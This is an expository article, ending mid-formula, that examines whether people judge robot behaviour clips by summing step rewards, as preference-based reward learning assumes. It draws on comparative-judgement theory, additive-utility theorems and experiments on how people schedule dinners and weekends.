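# Do people judge behaviour by adding up its steps? The psychological assumptions in additive, noisy models of preferences over trajectories

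## The standard model and what it assumes about the person judging

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what to do by asking people to compare examples of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of a robot, a simulated car or a game-playing program and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of such choices, an algorithm works out a scoring rule that would explain them, and the machine then trains to get a high score. The approach belongs to a wider family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

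To infer a scoring rule from a person's choices, the algorithm needs a model of how the person chose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) observe that nearly all recent work assumes people tend to favour the clip whose moments add up to more reward, with some random error. Engineers adopted this assumption because it makes learning possible, but it is also a claim about human judgement that could be false.

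### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, the agent might control a small robot crossing a cluttered room. At each time step, the robot is in some state, such as its position and the furniture's, and takes an action, such as rolling forward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, which the person judging sees as a clip. The reward function gives each step a number, and the agent's task is to make the sum of those numbers large.

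Someone has to supply the reward function, and writing one by hand can be hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and choice of lane, among other things. They wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward function for driving well. They had an expert demonstrate the task instead. But people have trouble demonstrating some tasks, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and they also find it hard to score a trajectory numerically. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore asked people only which of two trajectories they preferred.

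### From steps to a choice

The model starts with features. At each step the algorithm measures a few properties of what is happening and lists them as a vector, φ(s, a), where s is the state and a the action. For the robot let there be two: progress towards the goal, and bumps into furniture. Adding these vectors over the steps of a clip gives a list of counts. Each feature also has a weight, and the clip's total is each count times its weight, summed (a dot product):

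R(clip) = w · Σ φ(s, a)

Counting the features first and weighting the counts afterwards gives the same total as giving each step its own reward, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), and adding the rewards. The second method is the model's psychological account of how a person judges behaviour. For a segment, the sum is called the partial return.

What remains is the choice between clips A and B. The usual formula is the logistic choice rule, which also goes by the names of Bradley-Terry, Luce and Boltzmann:

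P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either clip. When β is large, they almost always choose the clip with the higher total.

Suppose progress has weight 1 and a bump has weight −2, and let β be 1. Clip A shows four units of progress and one bump, so its total is 4 − 2 = 2. Clip B shows three units of progress and no bump, so its total is 3. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person picks B. The model treats the other 27 per cent of choices, where the person picks A, as errors.

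A learner works in reverse, inferring the weights from the choices. Clip A has exactly one more unit of progress than clip B and one more bump, so a choice of A is evidence that a unit of progress adds more to a clip's total than a bump takes away. If the person never erred, a single such answer would prove it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how, as β goes to infinity, every answer becomes a hard inequality that the weights must satisfy. With a finite β, an answer only changes how likely different weights are. The standard training criterion, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks B and 1.31 if the person picks A. The learner adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all the answers.

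Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the size of the weights, because doubling both weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out for this reason, but it matters when we want to say that one person or question is noisier than another.

Some authors replace the logistic curve with the normal one. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference in totals by √2 σ, where σ sets the amount of noise, and looks up the result in the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the two clips above give 0.76 instead of 0.73, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

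### Where the parts came from

The noise is the oldest part of the standard model. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, on how people compare weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting. Each item sets off what Thurstone called a discriminal process in the observer. This process can vary between occasions, so the same comparison can come out differently. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the logistic version its usual statistical form in 1952, and Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* later named food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of use. A lifted weight or a food sample has no steps, so nothing in this tradition required the observer to add anything up over time.

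The sum came from Abbeel and Ng, who used it to model an expert driver's goal, not the judgement of someone watching. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise a weighted sum of features, discounted so that later steps count for less, and they computed the average feature totals that the expert's driving produces. If the agent's totals come within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weights of bounded size its total reward is also within ε of the expert's. This guarantee holds even when the algorithm never finds the expert's true weights. It requires the expert's goal to be roughly a weighted sum of the chosen features, but it doesn't depend on how a spectator would rate a video of the drive.

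Robotics researchers combined comparison and summation in the following decade. Sadigh and colleagues learned driving rewards from comparisons in simulation and then ran a study with real users. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to Atari games and simulated robots. They replaced the hand-written features and weights with a neural network that gives each step a reward, but kept the sum and the logistic rule. Their contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, took three to five seconds per answer on average, and worked between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. The researchers also assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. With that correction, the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and no probability can exceed 0.95.

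The formula is still in use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the logistic rule over summed step rewards as the standard framework. Larian and colleagues use the linear version with a discounted sum. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the discounted sum and the logistic rule but have a neural network score each step of a simulated off-road robot's path. They collected 350 human comparisons, trained the network on 90 per cent of them and used the rest to check it.

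These papers use two easily confused sums, one over the features within a step and the other over the steps within a clip. Christiano and colleagues replaced the sum over features with a neural network but kept the sum over steps. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses a weighted sum of features, but each feature describes a whole trajectory and need not be a sum over steps. Bıyık and colleagues mention the minimum distance to the closest car, which can't be calculated by adding up steps. If a car keeps well clear of others for a minute and then passes within a hand's breadth of one, its average distance is still large even though its minimum is tiny. From here on, "the additive assumption" refers to the sum over steps.

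### What the person has to be like

Taken literally, the formula implies several separate claims about the person judging, and some could be true of a given person while others are false.

The model assumes that the judge scores each step independently of the rest. A second bump lowers the total by as much as the first, a bump just before the goal counts the same as one at the start, and two clips with the same steps in a different order get the same total. How much this assumption rules out depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes a tally of earlier bumps, the second can carry a larger penalty and the total is still a sum. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in the Atari games, where the reward depends on the preceding four observations, and they note that a network with memory could take in the whole sequence. If the state did include the whole sequence, the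 assumption would rule out nothing, so it has content only once someone has fixed a state that leaves out most of the past.

The model also assumes that the judge adds the scores accurately and with equal weight. The robot clips of Christiano and colleagues ran to between 15 and 60 time steps, so a contractor who compared two clips by summing would have had to add as many as 120 numbers in about four seconds. Nobody supposes that this happens, so the claim has to be that some quicker process gives the same answers as the sum would. Christiano and colleagues remark that leaving out discounting amounts to treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that discounting would also have been a reasonable choice. But discounting is no weaker an assumption. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Nayak and colleagues list, the eighth step of a clip counts for less than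 half as much as the first, whereas psychological findings on remembered episodes, such as the peak-end rule, suggest that the last moments get extra weight.

The standard model adds up only the steps within a clip and ignores where the clip starts or where it is heading. Suppose clip A ends with the robot one step from the goal and clip B ends with it wedged behind a sofa. If B has the higher total, the model still predicts that people are more likely to prefer B. Knox and colleagues think people care about where a clip starts and where it is heading, and propose a rival model that rates a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones.

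The chance of an error depends only on the difference between the totals. A clip with 30 units of progress and 14 bumps also has a total of 2, so clip B beats it with the same probability as it beats clip A, 0.73, even though the new clip is much harder to weigh up. A model need not assume this. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, start from a version of Thurstone's model in which the noise grows with the difference between the two clips' feature counts. If each weight in their formula has a variance of 1, clip B beats clip A with probability 0.76 but beats the new clip with probability only 0.51.

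Finally, the model assumes that the error has the same size for every pair and every person, because it uses a single β. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone distinguished Case III, in which some items produce more variable impressions than others, from Case V, in which all are equally variable, and looked for a criterion to decide which case fits a set of data. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he described the ideal application of the law as one observer judging each pair several hundred times. Reward learning usually has one answer per pair and often pools the answers of several people, so it is hard to check whether the size of the error is constant.

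A model with a single β also cannot represent a person who overlooks something. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the usual model does not account for attention, and gives every feature its own rationality parameter on every question, set to zero if the person did not attend to that feature. A viewer who misses the bump in clip A sees totals of 4 and 3 and now prefers A with probability 0.73. The standard model would count a choice of A as one of the 27 per cent of random errors, but this error is systematic and will recur whenever bumps are hard to see.

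### Bewley and Lecue's concession

Papers that use the model rarely discuss what it assumes about the person judging, but Bewley and Lecue do. Their method sorts steps into regions of the state-action space, counts how many steps of a trajectory fall in each region, multiplies each count by that region's reward, and adds the results, so the whole method depends on additivity. In an appendix, they say this assumes a person who assesses each state-action pair independently and then performs "an accurate unweighted sum" over the trajectory.

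They argue that whether this holds depends partly on how the experimenter shows the clips. If one clip follows the other, the first can serve as an anchor for the second. If the clips are videos rather than static plots, watching them is an experience that unfolds over time, and the viewer may give extra weight to intense moments and to late ones. In their own experiment, Bewley and Lecue played the two videos side by side on an endless loop and let participants take as long as they liked, hoping to partly reduce this peak-end effect. The precaution seems sensible, since a viewer on the fifth pass relies less on memory. But every pass still ends at the same point, and the appendix reports no measurement of whether the precaution worked.

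Bewley and Lecue consider another problem more fundamental, and looping does not address it. People reason about what might have happened and what is about to happen. If the features do not register danger, a robot that nearly falls down the stairs and recovers has the same recorded steps as one that executes a daring turn under full control, yet a viewer may well rate the first one lower. A viewer may also judge a clip by what seems likely to happen next. The feature counts include neither what might have happened nor what the viewer expects. However, Bewley and Lecue also note, citing an earlier review of how people teach agents, that methods that ignore the anticipated future have had positive results.

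They conclude that the sum is used for its simplicity and mathematical convenience, not because there is good evidence that it is psychologically valid, and that it may significantly mis-model human judgement. It is convenient because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of step rewards. If the human's verdict on a whole trajectory is also modelled as a sum, the learned reward function can go straight into any of these algorithms. The requirement for a sum therefore comes from the algorithm that will train the agent, not from psychology.

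### Description, standard or approximation

What would count against the model depends on what its user means by it, and there are at least three things to mean.

The standard model may describe how people choose. If so, experiments in which people's choices don't follow the sum of the steps' rewards count directly against it, provided the people and the clips resemble those in reward learning.

The additive model may be a standard that judges should meet. The instructions Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors fit this reading. They told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen", to judge only by events they saw, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. For a task in which a robot arm reaches for a dot, they also explained how to combine moments, saying that being near the dot for a while and far away for a while is worse than staying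 at a middling distance throughout. A sum can give the same ranking if the penalty per step grows faster than the distance. Distances of 0 and 2 add up to the same as 1 and 1, but their squares add up to 4 against 2. The instruction for a hopping robot fits a sum less well, because movement to the right came first and height was only a tiebreaker. With fixed weights on the two, enough height would make up for some lost ground, contrary to the instruction.

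If the model is a standard for how people should judge, then untrained people judging differently is not an objection to it. The relevant questions are whether instructions change how people judge and whether this is the right standard to teach them. Knox and colleagues explicitly distinguish between a normative analysis of how we would want people to choose, given how much their choices would reveal about the reward, and a descriptive analysis of how people actually choose.

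The model may instead be a useful approximation, wrong in detail but good enough to train an agent. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) defends the weighted sum of features in this way, arguing that it is a reasonable assumption because the features can be as complex as one likes. That is true, but someone has to find those features. Bıyık and colleagues call linearity a strong and highly restrictive assumption, and illustrate it with a robot playing mini-golf at eight targets of different value. A linear reward needs many features, such as the distance to each target, while a more flexible reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot. The defence also supports summing over steps only if some of the complex features describe whole trajectories, and then the training algorithm may no longer have a reward for each step.

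The best evidence for the approximation is that agents trained this way have learned their tasks. Christiano and colleagues trained agents that performed well on most tasks with feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions. On some tasks, agents that learned from people did better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that human answers may give a better-shaped reward, one that guides learning more helpfully along the way. If that is right, the contractors were not adding up the task's own reward. They may have been adding up some other reward or not adding at all, and a high score for the trained agent is compatible with both.

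## When a preference over sequences can be written as a sum

An experimenter doesn't need to know a viewer's step rewards to test whether the viewer could be adding them up. If some set of step rewards reproduces the viewer's choices, those choices must show certain regularities, whatever the values of the rewards. Economists and mathematical psychologists worked out most of these regularities, mainly to study how people choose between plans for future consumption, decades before anyone trained a robot on human comparisons.

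### Changing a shared step

If a viewer judges sequences by adding up their steps, whatever two sequences share at a step does not affect the choice between them. This property is called preferential independence. For example, two ten-step clips might both show the robot rolling over bare floor at step four, which adds the same amount to both totals. If the robot bumped a chair at step four in both clips instead, both totals would fall by the same amount, so the viewer's preference would stay the same. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) lists additivity, strong separability and the sure-thing principle among the property's other names.

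It is obvious that adding implies independence. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, under some further conditions, independence also implies adding. In Wakker's version of the theorem, all sequences have the same length, what happens at each step varies over a range without gaps, and at least three of the steps matter to the viewer. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and continuous in the sense that tiny changes to a sequence never make the preference jump. Given all that, independence holds exactly when some continuous sum reproduces the ranking:

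V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

The ranking fixes this sum up to a choice of zero and unit, much as with temperature scales.

The fine print matters for clips. Speed and distance vary without gaps, but a bump either happens or doesn't, and for all-or-nothing steps independence is no longer enough. Wakker gives an example that comes down to three steps, each of them good, neutral or bad. With the third step neutral, the viewer doesn't care whether a single bad step comes first or second, and doesn't care about the order of one good and one bad step. But the viewer would rather have a single good step first than second. The ranking of all 27 sequences satisfies independence, yet no sum can reproduce it. The two indifferences give two equations:

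v₁(bad) + v₂(neutral) = v₁(neutral) + v₂(bad)

v₁(good) + v₂(bad) = v₁(bad) + v₂(good)

Adding them and cancelling leaves v₁(good) + v₂(neutral) = v₁(neutral) + v₂(good), which contradicts the preference for having the good step first.

For finite sets of sequences, ruling out every such case takes an endless list of conditions, and Wakker sees no straightforward way to test them. Instead of testing conditions, an analyst can have a computer search for step rewards that fit a given set of answers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) provides an efficient algorithm for this. It turns each "A over B" into an inequality between two sums, then either returns a reward function or reports that none exists. However, people make errors, so an exact fit will fail for almost any large set of answers. The individual conditions remain useful because an experimenter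 can test one by asking the same pair of questions many times.

### Stationarity, discounting and order

Debreu's sum is less restrictive than the standard model's because a bump can lower the total by 1 at step two and by 5 at step nine, whereas the standard model uses one reward rule for every step. *Discounted Utility and Present Value* (Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues, 2015) sets out which conditions on the ranking lead to which kind of sum. The table adds a test on clips for each.

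| The ranking satisfies | The total becomes | Test on clips |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + … | Change a step that both clips share. The preference should stay. |
| Independence and stationarity | v(x₁) + γv(x₂) + γ²v(x₃) + … | Take a last step that both clips share and move it to the front of both. The preference should stay. |
| Independence and symmetry | v(x₁) + v(x₂) + v(x₃) + … | Put the steps of a clip in a different order. The viewer should be indifferent between the two versions. |

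Stationarity means that preferences depend on how far apart events are, not on when the sequence starts. It yields a single value function v and a constant discount factor γ. For a clip of fixed length, γ may exceed 1, so a viewer who gives steadily more weight to later moments could pass the stationarity test but fail the symmetry test. Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues also looked at a sum with a single value function and freely varying weights, but found no similarly simple condition for it.

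The best-known theorem about discounting, published by Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, deals with infinite sequences. His axioms unintentionally required the value of a single period to be bounded, and *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a version that corrects this. It has two central conditions. Trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on what comes later, and dropping a shared first period, so that everything else happens one period sooner, must not change the preference. The second condition, called stationarity, extends the first to later periods. Putting a shared period in front of the sequences shows that trade-offs between periods two and three don't depend on the other periods either, and so on. The theorem also requires continuity, a first period that matters, and a distant future that has little effect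 on preferences. Preferences that meet these conditions can be written as a discounted sum with a unique discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The paper calls stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model.

Another test of additivity is to append a step. If both clips get the same extra step at the end, the preference between them should not change. If only one clip gets it, the step should help or hurt according to its own reward, however good or bad the clip was before. By contrast, a mildly pleasant final second would raise an averaging viewer's opinion of a poor clip and lower their opinion of an excellent one. Comparing clips of unequal length also helps locate the zero point of the reward scale. Clips of equal length can't do this, because adding 5 to every step's reward changes none of the comparisons between them.

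If choices follow the logistic rule, a single reversed answer proves nothing, but the tests become more precise because the rule depends only on the difference in totals. If viewers pick clip B over clip A 73 per cent of the time, they should still do so at the same rate after the experimenter changes a step the clips share. Moving a shared step to the front multiplies the difference by γ, so with γ = 0.9 the figure drops to 71 per cent.

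Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues prefer a test that produces a number. Applied to the robot, the test measures how much extra progress at the first step would make up for a bump at step seven. If a viewer adds up the steps, this amount may depend on what else happens at those two steps but not on what happens at any other step, which researchers can check with an ordinary regression. Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues describe separability as arguably the most questionable assumption in most models of choice over time. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, report that people violate it when they plan restaurant dinners.

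These tests are hard to apply to behaviour because Debreu's theorem assumes that any first step can be combined with any second step. A robot that is behind the sofa at step four can't be at the front door at step five. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that many combinations of steps are impossible, so the older theorems do not carry over directly. The tests work only with events that can be inserted anywhere in a sequence, such as a bump that leaves the robot on course.

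### Why gambles reveal more than finished clips

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start instead from preferences between gambles over trajectories. If a viewer ranks clip X above Y and Y above Z, we still can't tell whether they would prefer Y for certain or a coin toss between X and Z, because the ranking leaves open how much better X is than Y. Preferences between gambles supply this information. If X has value 1 and Z has value 0, the value of Y is the probability p at which the viewer finds Y exactly as good as a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that, for this to work, preferences over gambles must be complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse the preference between them. A person who meets these conditions acts as if maximising expected value, on a scale that is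 fixed except for its zero and unit.

An agent in a random environment maximises an expected total, so training depends on more than how people rank finished clips. If one viewer values a clip at its total and another values it at the square root of its total, they agree about every pair of finished clips, and both pass all the tests above. But they can disagree about policies. Suppose one policy always scores 4 and another scores 0 or 9 with equal chance. The first viewer prefers the risky policy because its average score is 4.5. The second prefers the safe one, because the square root of 4 is 2 and the average of 0 and 3 is 1.5. In reward learning people compare finished clips, so the direction of their answers can't distinguish these viewers. Their error rates might, but only if one assumes that the frequency of errors measures how much better one clip is.

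*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that some sensible goals, such as those with a constraint on an average, break the mixing condition. The robot's goal might be to make as much progress as possible while averaging at most one bump per run. A policy with two units of progress and no bumps is then better than one with five units and two bumps, because the second exceeds the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with one that does nothing reverses the preference. The first mixture averages one unit with no bumps and the second averages 2.5 units with one bump, so both are within the limit and the second makes more progress.

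### Axioms for sequences of actions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions alone allow a separate value for every trajectory, with no connection between them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness: if two gambles both follow the same past, the preference between them is the same as it would be without that past. This is still not enough for a sum. They prove that it gives each step t two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows:

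u(t, then the rest) = r(t) + m(t) · u(the rest)

Suppose a bump has a reward of −2 and also halves the value of whatever comes after it, perhaps because the viewer has lost confidence in the robot. The bump doesn't change which continuation the viewer prefers, so the viewer is memoryless, but the value of a sequence is no longer the sum of its steps' rewards.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover the sum by strengthening the axiom, so that replacing one past with another must leave the preference unchanged even when that past occurs in only one branch of a gamble. In one coin-toss gamble, heads gives a bump followed by four units of progress, and tails gives nothing. In another, heads gives the bump alone, and tails gives the four units alone. A viewer who adds up the steps is indifferent, since both gambles are worth 1 on average. The viewer who loses confidence values the first at 0 and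 the second at 1, and the stronger axiom rules out this preference.

The stronger axiom also has a consequence that doesn't involve gambles. If a viewer prefers the first half of clip A to the first half of clip B, and the second half of A to the second half of B, they should prefer the whole of A. Memorylessness doesn't guarantee this. Suppose A's two halves are worth 1 and 4 on their own, and B's are worth 0 and 3.5. If A's first half reduces the value of what follows by 50%, A is worth 1 + 2 = 3 in total and B is worth 3.5, so the viewer prefers B.

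Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result with a single axiom that also covers discounted sums. Under this axiom, putting a step t before two continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy the axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions exactly when a reward and a discount for each step can reproduce them. If γ(t) is 1 for every step, the axiom is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity. There is also a computer-checkable version of the proof.

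These theorems apply only to preferences that satisfy their axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond to the objection that people's behaviour departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model by distinguishing between expressing a goal and behaving in pursuit of it. They presume that people can express their goals rationally. That may be reasonable for a designer who writes down what a system should do. In reward learning, however, the machine learns the goal only from people's quick choices between clips, which are themselves behaviour.

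Some evidence suggests that people can ignore the past. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) offered participants a choice between £8 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £14. Some faced this choice at once, while others reached it only if they got through earlier risks, which they had a one in four chance of doing. The economists found no evidence that this history changed people's choices. They also call this principle separability, but it concerns choices within a decision tree and is close to memorylessness, not to adding. The history in the experiment was also a matter of luck, whereas a viewer may learn something about a robot from its earlier bumps.

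Continuity can also fail, for instance when a viewer follows the hopping-robot instruction exactly and uses height only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) covers such preferences by dropping continuity and keeping memorylessness. Each step then gets a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single number, and the multiplier is a matrix.

### Tasks that no step reward can express

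Abel and colleagues ask what a designer can convey through a reward that depends only on the current state and action, which they call a Markov reward. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

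In a smaller example, there are two states and two actions, a and b, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. The reward for action a is r₁(a) in the first state and r₂(a) in the second, and likewise for b. Among runs that visit each state once, the acceptable ones have totals r₁(a) + r₂(b) and r₁(b) + r₂(a), while the unacceptable ones have r₁(a) + r₂(a) and r₁(b) + r₂(b). The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable totals, so if the acceptable runs share the top score, the unacceptable ones must share it too. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure of additive rewards to a violation of their axiom about putting a step in front, because which action is better in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first.

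Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not rare in these environments, but people don't choose tasks at random, so the proportions don't indicate how often a real task would fail.

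### The reply that the state can remember

The usual answer to all this is to put more of the past into the state, as with the tally of earlier bumps. Bowling and colleagues give the general recipe. Let u(h) be the value of a history h, and define the reward of the next step t as the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added over a clip, everything cancels except the value of the whole clip. So any preference that has a value function u also has an additive reward, with no further assumption. A goal like the limit on average bumps still can't be written this way, because it has no such u over gambles.

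Suppose a viewer forgives the first bump, takes off 2 for the second and ignores any after that. Given two-step clips with the same first step, this viewer prefers a clean second step if the first has a bump, but is indifferent if the first is clean. The preference depends on the step the clips share, so no sum over plain steps can fit it, even though the viewer would pass the reordering test because only the number of bumps counts. A sum does fit if each step includes a tally of bumps so far, with the values 0, 1, and 2 or more, and the reward is −2 when the tally goes from 1 to 2.

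A tally like this is a simple reward machine, which tracks chosen past events and sets the reward based on them. The reply is correct in the sense that reward machines can produce some rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example.

But it also multiplies the number of states. A room with 100 positions now has 300 states, and if four other kinds of event need their own tallies, it has 24,300. If the viewer cares about the order of events as well as their number, the state must hold the sequence itself. Recording only whether each step had a bump gives 32,768 possible histories for a clip of 15 steps, and more than a billion billion for one of 60. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

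The learner must also estimate separate weights for first, second and later bumps, and only clips with at least two bumps provide data on the second-bump weight. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of a bump, about 26 per cent of 15-step clips contain at least one bump, but only 3.5 per cent contain two or more. The learner therefore needs roughly seven times as many clips to get the same number of examples with a second bump as with any bump.

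Short clips cause another problem. If the robot bumped a chair before the clip began, the tally is already 1, and the model predicts that the viewer will penalise the next bump. The viewer sees only the clip, so they think that bump is the first and forgive it. Restarting the tally with each clip would match the viewer's answers, but the agent will train on whole runs, where the tally has to start at the beginning.

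The reply also makes the additive claim harder to refute. There are four possible two-step clips: no bump, a bump at the first step, a bump at the second, and two bumps. They can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed. A single weight for bumps permits only 3 of these rankings, so a viewer's ranking could easily refute it. The tally permits 13. A state that holds the whole history permits all 75, and the shared-step test then can't be applied, because two clips never share a state again once they have diverged.

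The experimenter therefore has to choose the tallies before looking at the answers. The three-value tally can still be tested. If it is right, a third bump should make no difference, and two bumps close together should be exactly as bad as two far apart.

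## How people choose between planned sequences of events

Changing a step that two options share is the simplest way to test whether people add up steps. Researchers did this with restaurant meals long before they could do it with robot clips. In the best-known experiments, by Loewenstein and Prelec, students and visitors to a Chicago science museum chose between plans for their own coming weeks, such as which restaurant to visit on which Friday.

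### Saving the better dinner for later

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86 per cent chose the French. Of these, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when the students had to schedule both dinners, one in each month, 57 per cent put the French dinner second.

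Suppose each dinner contributes its value times a weight for its date. The answers about the French dinner alone imply that the earlier Friday has more weight, while the answers about the pair imply that the later one does. Debreu's more general sum, with a separate value function for each date, could still fit both answers if having Greek food early were worth enough. However, the pattern was the same when "dinner at home" replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights, so both questions then offered practically the same two options, and no way of valuing sequences, additive or not, can explain different answers to the same question. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that mentioning both dinners makes people see a sequence, and that people like sequences to improve.

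They also asked 48 museum visitors to schedule two weekends away, one with an irritating aunt who cooks badly and one with former colleagues they liked. When the dates were this weekend and the next, 90 per cent put the aunt first, and 83 per cent did so when the dates were 26 and 27 weeks away. Only 52 per cent put her first when the dates were this weekend and 26 weeks from now.

If people always put the aunt first on neighbouring weekends, the weights must rise from each weekend to the next, so people should also put the aunt first over a six-month gap. Loewenstein and Prelec treat the long-gap result as a reversal, although a bare majority, 52 per cent, still put the aunt first. The counts do show a conflict for some individuals. Over the long gap, 23 visitors put their friends first, but only five and eight did so for the two pairs of neighbouring weekends. At least ten people therefore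 put the aunt first in both neighbouring pairs and the friends first over the long gap. A weighted sum fits these ten only if the weights fall somewhere in the intervening weeks, which the survey did not ask about.

Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, raise a different doubt. People may just want to get an unpleasant visit over with, and might want that even if nobody mentioned a second weekend.

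### The lobster dinner

A more direct test of adding involved 37 Yale undergraduates who planned three weekends. Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, give the full results:

| Plan | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 16% |
| B | Home | French | Home | 84% |
| C | French | Home | Lobster | 54% |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 46% |

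The students chose between A and B, then between C and D. The only difference between the two questions is that a lobster dinner replaces the third evening at home in both plans. In an additive model, this changes the value of both plans by the same amount, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. This holds for any weights on the weekends, even if each weekend has its own value function. Yet at least 14 of the 37 students must have chosen B and then C. Logistic random error doesn't explain this either, since it would have left D's share near 84 per cent.

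Loewenstein and Prelec explain these choices by people's desire to spread good events over the whole period. Plan A ends with two dull weekends, and plan D crowds both treats into the last two weekends. A dislike of drops from one weekend to the next would instead favour D, the only plan of the four that never gets worse. People with that dislike should prefer D to C even more strongly than they prefer B to A.

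Another possibility is that people care which evenings fall on successive weekends. In plan D the French dinner comes just before the lobster, and two rich meals in a row might be too much. To rule this out, Loewenstein and Prelec added an evening at home after each of the first two weekends. Plan C became French, home, home, home, lobster, and plan D became home, home, French, home, lobster. If a plan's value is the sum of its weekends' values plus a bonus or penalty for each adjacent pair, changing the fifth weekend from home to lobster affects only that weekend's own value and its pairing with the fourth, which is an evening at home in every plan. C and D therefore gain the same amount, and the preference should still not change.

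Preferences did change between the two pairs. Of 51 museum visitors, 88 per cent preferred B to A, but they split almost evenly between C and D. C's share is 51 per cent in the 1993 paper and 49 per cent in the 1991 paper, so it is unclear whether the majority reversed. By either figure, at least about 19 people must have switched, and an effect between neighbouring weekends can't explain why. A sum could fit their choices if the state included a count of the weekends since the last treat, but as usual this would mean more states and more weights to learn.

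People also infer the relevant period from the question. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 visitors when they would use two coupons for free dinners. The median delay before the second dinner was 8 weeks with no deadline, 12 weeks with a four-month deadline and 26 weeks with a two-year deadline. The deadlines led people to spread the dinners over the time allowed, although a deadline should only make people go earlier. If viewers of clips do something similar, the experimenter's choice of where to cut a clip could affect how they judge the events in it.

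### Improvement and spreading in a formula

Loewenstein and Prelec turned these two motives into a formula. Let U be the total value of a sequence of n events. If that value were spread evenly, a fraction t/n of it would have arrived by step t. The formula compares this with what has actually arrived:

d(t) = (t/n) · U − (u₁ + … + u(t))

A positive d(t) means that more than an even share of the good things is still to come. The value of the sequence is then

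V = U + β · Σ d(t) + σ · Σ |d(t)|

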